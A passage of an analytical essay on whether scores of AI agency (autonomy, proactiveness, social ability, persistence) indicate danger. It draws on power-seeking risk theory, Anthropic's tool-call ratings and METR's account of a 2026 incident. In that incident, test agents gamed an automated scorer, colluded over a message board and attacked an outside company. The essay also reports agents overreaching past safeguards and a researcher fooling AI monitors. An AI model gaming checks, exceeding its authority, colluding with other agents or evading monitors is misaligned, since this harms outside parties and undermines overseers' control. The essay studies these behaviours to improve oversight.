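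Claude Code gets A.3 because people still make most of the planning decisions in its sessions. OpenClaw works in much the same way when its owner sends a request. During a heartbeat, it is more like the Waymo car, because it handles routine checks alone and contacts a person when something needs attention. The table reflects the heartbeat only in OpenClaw's range of A.3 to A.4.

Both agents get E.3, but for different reasons. Claude Code can make substantial changes to a program, but a person usually decides whether to release them, so its environment is mediated. OpenClaw sends messages that nobody can take back, which makes its environment physical under the rule above, but as configured here its effects are mostly small. Either could reach E.4 with more permissions, for example if Claude Code had credentials for a live server.

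The chat model gets GC.4, one level above ChatGPT-3.5, because current Claude models can reason through a problem with many dependent parts. It also gets G.4, one level above the published score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because current models handle most kinds of cognitive work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify how good a system must be to work "successfully" in a domain, so a scorer who expects expert performance might give it G.3.

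Xbiff's E.2 grade follows from the published profiles, though it looks odd. If ChatGPT-3.5 has constrained impact in a mediated environment because people act on its replies, so does a mail icon that prompts its user to open the mailbox. The category is too broad to distinguish a program that signals new mail from one that holds a conversation.

The newer levels rank the four systems consistently, with no level falling from left to right across the columns. Most people would probably choose the same order, but the older criteria don't produce it, because xbiff rates higher than the chat model on autonomy and reactivity. The newer scales leave something out, though, because they have no separate level for noticing a change promptly, which is what xbiff does best.

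### Why the levels don't add up

The levels are ordinal, so they rank systems without establishing how far apart they are. The definitions don't make the step from A.2 to A.3 the same size as the step from A.3 to A.4, or as a step in generality. Adding up the levels in a profile would give AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and the Waymo car 14, but these totals would treat all the steps as equal.

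Numbering the levels differently can change which system ranks higher. Suppose the step from level 2 to level 3 is three times as big as the others, so that the six levels are worth 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. This numbering keeps the levels in the same order and fits the definitions equally well. Claude now scores 5 + 5 + 6 + 5 = 21 and the Waymo car 6 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 20, so the ranking reverses. Averages have the same problem.

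Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-cornered shape. Comparing the areas of these shapes is no better, because the area depends on which axes are opposite each other. With the axes at right angles, AlphaGo's shape has an area of 5 if goal complexity is opposite autonomy, and 6 if efficacy is opposite autonomy.

A scorer can still rank one system above another if the first scores at least as high on all four dimensions and higher on at least one. By this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The test does not rank the other three pairs. The Waymo car and Claude, for example, each score higher than the other on at least one dimension, so ranking them requires deciding whether autonomy and efficacy matter more than generality for the purpose at hand. Someone assessing accidents would weigh these dimensions differently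 from someone studying jobs.

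## Using the scores to judge danger

People often want an agency score so they know how worried to be, and some official thresholds encourage them to read it that way. According to Feng and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy classed systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing "significantly higher risk". Chan and colleagues suggested agreeing on a threshold of agency above which nobody could use a system in sectors such as energy, finance or health care. They also called for metrics of agency, so that researchers could study when agency causes harm and when it only accompanies it. None of the four properties on the 1995 list is about harm, although the list looks like a ready-made metric.

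### The properties that risk researchers name

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines one kind of disaster, in which AI systems take power from humans and humans never get it back. The systems he worries about have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
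- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to predict the results of gaining or keeping power, such as what would happen if the system stopped people from turning it off.

A thermostat doesn't meet Carlsmith's criteria because it doesn't plan. AlphaGo plans, but it doesn't qualify because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request qualifies only if it chooses the plan to advance its own objectives. But a system can qualify even if it pursues objectives only when given a task, or can only answer questions. Current chat models can describe what would follow from disabling their off switch, so strategic awareness probably excludes fewer systems than it did in 2021.

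Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. A system that does damage without seeking power is limited by the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. He compares such damage to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also names three properties, which it calls pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence covers knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have none. A goal-directed system prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning, and it needs a persistent state to keep track of those preferences. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI must have all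 three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most ways of losing control.

Removing a pillar is harder than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system confined to an isolated computer can still act through the people who talk to it. They propose a question-answering AI with no goals, but admit that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A scaffold does roughly the same thing to a chat model, so a judgement about a model's goal-directedness may no longer hold once a developer puts the model in a loop.

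Chan and colleagues worry about a wider range of harms, including slow ones. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. No single price it recommended was catastrophic, and it didn't need strategic awareness to have this effect.

The table matches the older criteria to the two lists of three. The last two rows have no counterpart in the 1990s criteria.

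| Property | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Not required | Not a separate pillar |
| Reactivity | Not required | Part of affordances, as the ability to observe |
| Proactiveness | Agentic planning, though a person may set the task | Goal-directedness |
| Social ability | Only as skill at persuasion | Only as dangerous skills, such as persuasion and collusion |
| Beliefs, desires and intentions | Models of the world, and objectives | Preferences, and possibly beliefs |
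| Persistence | Not required; the system may plan only occasionally | A persistent state |
| *New:* capability | Advanced capability | Intelligence |
| *New:* access to consequential tools | Not required | Affordances |

The 1995 list doesn't cover how capable a system is, what it has access to, or how long it keeps a goal. An agent that tidies one folder could get the same four scores as an agent that runs a power station. The persistence test adds a measure of how long a system keeps a goal, but it doesn't cover the other two.

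### High marks for harmless work

Xbiff scores higher than the chat model on both autonomy and reactivity, but the chat model can do more harm. At worst, xbiff raises a flag on an icon, whereas a malicious user could learn something dangerous from the chat model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates cases where an AI's own actions drive the harm from cases where it makes a harmful person more capable. The 1990s criteria could help only with the first kind. *Defining AI Agents* also associates low levels of autonomy with certain dangers, such as people relying too much on a system.

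The largest set of relevant data comes from Anthropic, in the same study that measured how long Claude Code works alone. The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the company's public API, the service through which other developers use Claude. They had Claude read each call along with the system prompt and the conversation, then rate it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Here are some of the clusters they published:

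| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Watching email and alerting people to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting hidden ways to steal credentials | 8.0 | 6.0 |

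The heartbeat checks have one of the highest autonomy scores and a risk score close to the minimum. Retrieving medical records has a much lower autonomy score but four times the risk score, because the records are sensitive no matter who requests them. Watching email for urgent messages is a more sophisticated version of what xbiff does, and its scores are about what we would expect from that comparison.

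The ten clusters that Anthropic published are poor evidence that more autonomous work is safer. The correlation between autonomy and risk across them is about −0.5, but Anthropic picked them because they were extreme on one score or the other, and picking cases this way produces a negative correlation even when two scores are unrelated. Anthropic also plotted all its clusters and found that only a few combined high autonomy with high risk.

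The risk score measures how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one is. Autonomy could make a harmful mistake more likely to get through without making it more severe. So although the data show that highly autonomous work is often low-stakes, they can't show that autonomy is harmless.

Anthropic lists further limits:

- The scores are for comparing actions with each other, so 4.4 doesn't mean four times as dangerous as 1.1.
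- Claude rated each call separately, which could miss harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps.
- Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it believes that many of the thefts were security tests.
- Clusters with too few calls or customers don't appear, and a rare use might be the one to worry about.

Since one model gave both ratings, its impression of a call's autonomy could also have influenced its view of the risk.

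Claude judged 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. That small share is still about 8,000 actions in the sample alone.

### An attack by agents with ordinary marks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

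Many of these agents had impossible tasks, since by one estimate 30–40% of the programs in the test had no weakness of the kind the agents were supposed to exploit. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent can drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible, and the sensible next step is to say so and stop. The agents gave up on solving the task as set but still aimed to get a passing score by fooling the automated scorer. According to METR, the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

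The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Within hours, they had a way to produce answers that it would have accepted, and because OpenAI had not set up such a check, they could have submitted those answers and passed. Their false belief is the simplest explanation of why they went on for days, which supports the mentalistic criteria in one respect.

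Suppose somebody had scored one of these agents beforehand, from OpenAI's plan for the test, and again afterwards from METR's account:

| Criterion | From the plan | From METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Reactivity | In part | In part |
| Proactiveness | In part | In part |
| Social ability | No | Yes |
| Mentalistic criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence | In part | No |

The marks in the middle column match Claude Code's, except that social ability is lower. Nobody would have picked these agents out as unusually dangerous from those marks. Even after the attack, proactiveness stays at "in part", because the agents chose the attack as a step towards a better score on work that somebody had given them. A coding agent that adds a missing database column gets the same mark for the same reason.

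The persistence score drops to "no" because the agents didn't stop when they found the task impossible. Someone who thought their goal was to get a passing score would instead call them extremely persistent. OpenAI calls the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, a "highly-persistent internal model". It is hard to be sure that persistence is what made the agents dangerous, though the name might suggest it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, and we can't say which kind of agent was more likely to join the attack without knowing how many of each took the test.

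The scores also don't separate the agents that attacked from those that didn't. Tens of thousands of agents had much the same setup, but only about 700 took part. Most of the rest never got involved with the message board. Of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Whether an agent took part depended mainly on whether it came across the others, which is a fact about its surroundings.

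It also matters whether the scorer assesses a single agent or the whole group. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed the work on. Some agents ran experiments that put their own passing score at risk so that the rest could learn something, though recruiters often looked for volunteers with little budget left, who had less to lose. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed. Even a careful assessment of one agent alone would have revealed little about the group.

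METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates under review. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents. These sometimes made errors, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models being investigated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that their efforts to disguise what they had done were mostly aimed at the scorer.

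### Overreach, and bids for power

The attack was much larger than earlier incidents, but its motive was familiar. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When agents faced hard tasks, they "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or to appear to have finished. METR defines overreach as knowingly going beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, for example by getting around a safeguard or using unauthorised resources. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

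These findings fit some theories of risk better than others. The disaster Carlsmith describes requires agents that seek power and resist correction. The cases METR collected look more like rule-breaking to finish an assigned task. The July attack mostly fits the same description, since the agents were trying to get a passing score.

Gathering access for a short-term task is related to seeking long-term power, though. Carlsmith expects agents to want power because it helps with almost any other goal. Greenblatt reports that some agents joined the July attack to obtain credentials or infrastructure that the whole group could share, a modest version of the same reasoning. An agent that gathers access to pass a test this week has taken a step towards power without any long-term plan. The absence of known bids for long-term power is therefore encouraging evidence about the agents' aims, but weaker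 evidence about what they would do if a task gave them reason to gather more power.

The study also suggests that limited skill held the agents back. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were notably worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an adversary's actions than at engineering work that is easy to check. Scores on the 1990s criteria would not reflect any of these weaknesses. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

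### How agency adds to danger

The scores could still be some evidence of danger if each property added a way for a system to cause harm, even if the property is harmless in most systems.

Autonomy removes a human check. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful mistakes. If a person reviews every action and catches nine of the ten, one gets through instead of all ten. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues more generally that autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction. It proposes five levels of autonomy, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. A system at either of the top two levels goes into a stricter category even when its capability alone would put it in a lower one.

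Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may also bring harder tasks.

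**Proactiveness** widens the range of things that can go wrong. An agent that works only on request can do harm only while doing a task someone gave it, but one that starts tasks on its own will sometimes act in situations nobody considered. The phone assistant that opened a shopping app on a guess did little damage, but a similar guess by an agent with a company's payment details could be expensive.

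**Social ability** lets errors and plans spread. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way to cheat. If they can't communicate, on average one agent will find it. If they can, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one finds it and all 1,000 learn it, so the expected number who know it rises to about 630. This assumes that every agent uses what it learns, which is too pessimistic for most groups but close to what happened in July.

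METR notes that the July agents may also have taken requests and assignments from other agents as orders. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. If this was the cause, the problem was partly that the agents used a skill their developers wanted, but with the wrong partners.

Reactivity is less closely connected to danger. An agent that responds within seconds leaves people less time to step in, but for some jobs, such as shutting off a leaking pipe, a slow agent is more dangerous.

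### Capability, access and oversight

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that harm depends on what a system can do, what it can reach, and whether somebody would notice and stop it, rather than on its marks. On this view, the heartbeat checks are safe because they mostly read and report, and retrieving medical records is riskier because of what the records contain. A coding agent's efficacy can rise from E.2 on a test copy of a database to E.4 on the live one while its marks stay the same, because only its access changes.

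The July attack fits this explanation well. The agents were good at hacking, and they could reach shared systems and, through them, each other and the Internet. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, which makes sense for a test of hacking ability. METR thinks the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it didn't study the question.

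*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that an AI's influence depends on its capabilities and permissions, including access to outside systems and the chance to keep acting, even when its own decisions drive the harm. The paper adds that a brief action can have lasting consequences and that a failure can happen without an agent outwitting anyone. For example, an agent could do lasting damage without persisting if it wiped the wrong disk in its first minute.

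Some security teams already work this way. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, lists questions the company asks when it reviews a new use of agents, including what untrusted content the agent reads, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, and how much damage could result. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email. If the agent reads none, the risk specific to agents is "near zero", according to the guide.

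The July attack shows that this is too confident. No outside attacker steered those agents. They influenced each other through messages they wrote themselves, and anyone reviewing the plan beforehand would not have listed those messages, because the agents weren't supposed to have any contact. The question about untrusted content is a good test for prompt injection, but an agent can also go wrong while pursuing the job it was given.

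The sceptic's explanation also relies on two of the 1990s properties. The question "Would somebody stop it?" concerns whether the agent acts without human intervention, which is part of the definition of autonomy. Social ability matters too, since a full list of what an agent can reach has to include other agents. So the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The sceptic is right that a score is of little use without knowing the agent's capability and access, and that reactivity and the mentalistic criteria add least. But autonomy and social ability matter in both accounts, and the better reason to keep scoring them is that the scores show where to look for a failure of oversight.

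The three measures also affect one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that people become less able to monitor, understand and correct an agent as its capability and access to tools grow. Oversight that worked for last year's model may therefore fail for this year's, even with the same permissions.

To settle whether the scores help judge danger, researchers would need to score a set of deployments on the 1990s criteria and on capability, access and oversight. Some of those deployments would need to have caused harm, and many would need not to have. Anthropic's data on tool calls has ratings rather than recorded harms, and the July attack is a single case with no matched comparison. Until someone does this study, the argument rests mostly on mechanisms and examples.

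### A procedure

A scorer who has the 1990s marks and needs a judgement about danger could proceed like this.

1. **Measure capability separately.** *Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so an autonomy score may already have some capability mixed into it. The useful tests are of skills that could do harm in this deployment, such as hacking for an agent with network access. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for how much autonomy its organisation allows, and lets the first inform the second without deciding it.

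2. **List what the system can reach.** For each tool, the scorer should record whether it only reads or can also change things, whose account it uses, who would be affected by a mistake, and whether anybody could undo it. The list should include other agents, and anything the system could reach if its isolation failed. In July, the plan and the reality differed on exactly this point.

3. **Test the oversight.** The scorer can check human reviewers with planted proposals, as in the test of approvals, and can attack the monitoring software in a similar way. METR had a researcher play the part of an AI trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. So the scorer should also find out whether anyone, or any program, reads the agent's reasoning.

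4. **Use the marks to decide what else to test.** Each one suggests a different failure:

| Mark | What to find out |
|---|---|
| "Yes" for autonomy | Who would notice a harmful action, and how soon? |
| "Yes" or "in part" for proactiveness | Does the system stay within its authority when it chooses its own steps? |
| "Yes" for social ability | Does it obey requests from agents that have no authority over it? |
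| "No" for social ability | What prevents contact with other agents, and has anybody tried to get past it? |
| Any mark for persistence | Given an impossible task, does it report the problem, or look for another way to seem successful? |

5. **Judge the combination.** Adding the numbers up hides the cases that matter, since a very capable agent with no access and a feeble one with a great deal could get the same total. The scorer should describe the worst outcome that the system's skill and access make possible, then ask whether the oversight tested in step 3 would prevent it.

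6. **Repeat after changes.** A new model, tool or permission can change the answer while every 1990s mark stays the same.

Some organisations will still want numerical scores. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme written with banks in mind, scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10, its autonomy from 1 to 5, and its tools by a weighted count with an upper limit. The autonomy scale runs from approval of every action to no human review of individual actions. The scheme requires the head of the business line to assign the impact score and the chief risk officer, or a delegate, to sign it, which is a sensible safeguard against optimistic scoring. But an agent gets a 10 for impact if it can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". The lack of a human check therefore raises both the impact and autonomy scores, so anyone who combines them counts it twice. It would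 be cleaner to score impact as if there were no human supervision, and measure supervision only on the autonomy scale.

The procedure gives roughly these results for the four systems and one extra configuration of Claude Code. They are judgements based on documentation, and step 3 could change any of them.

| System | Capability | Access | Oversight | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | Almost none | An icon | Hardly needed | Negligible |
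| Chat model without tools | High | Whoever reads its replies | The developer can check each reply | Mainly misuse by people |
| Claude Code, default settings | High | One user's files and commands | A classifier, and a user who can interrupt | Moderate |
| Claude Code with live server credentials | High | Customers' data | The same | High until somebody tests the oversight |
| OpenClaw | High | Its owner's messaging accounts | The owner may see a message only after it has gone | Moderate, and higher with each account the owner connects |

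The two configurations of Claude Code score the same on the 1990s criteria, and the difference in danger between them comes entirely from their credentials. OpenClaw also has the same scores, but its heartbeat runs when nobody is at the keyboard, so its owner should start by testing what it does unattended.
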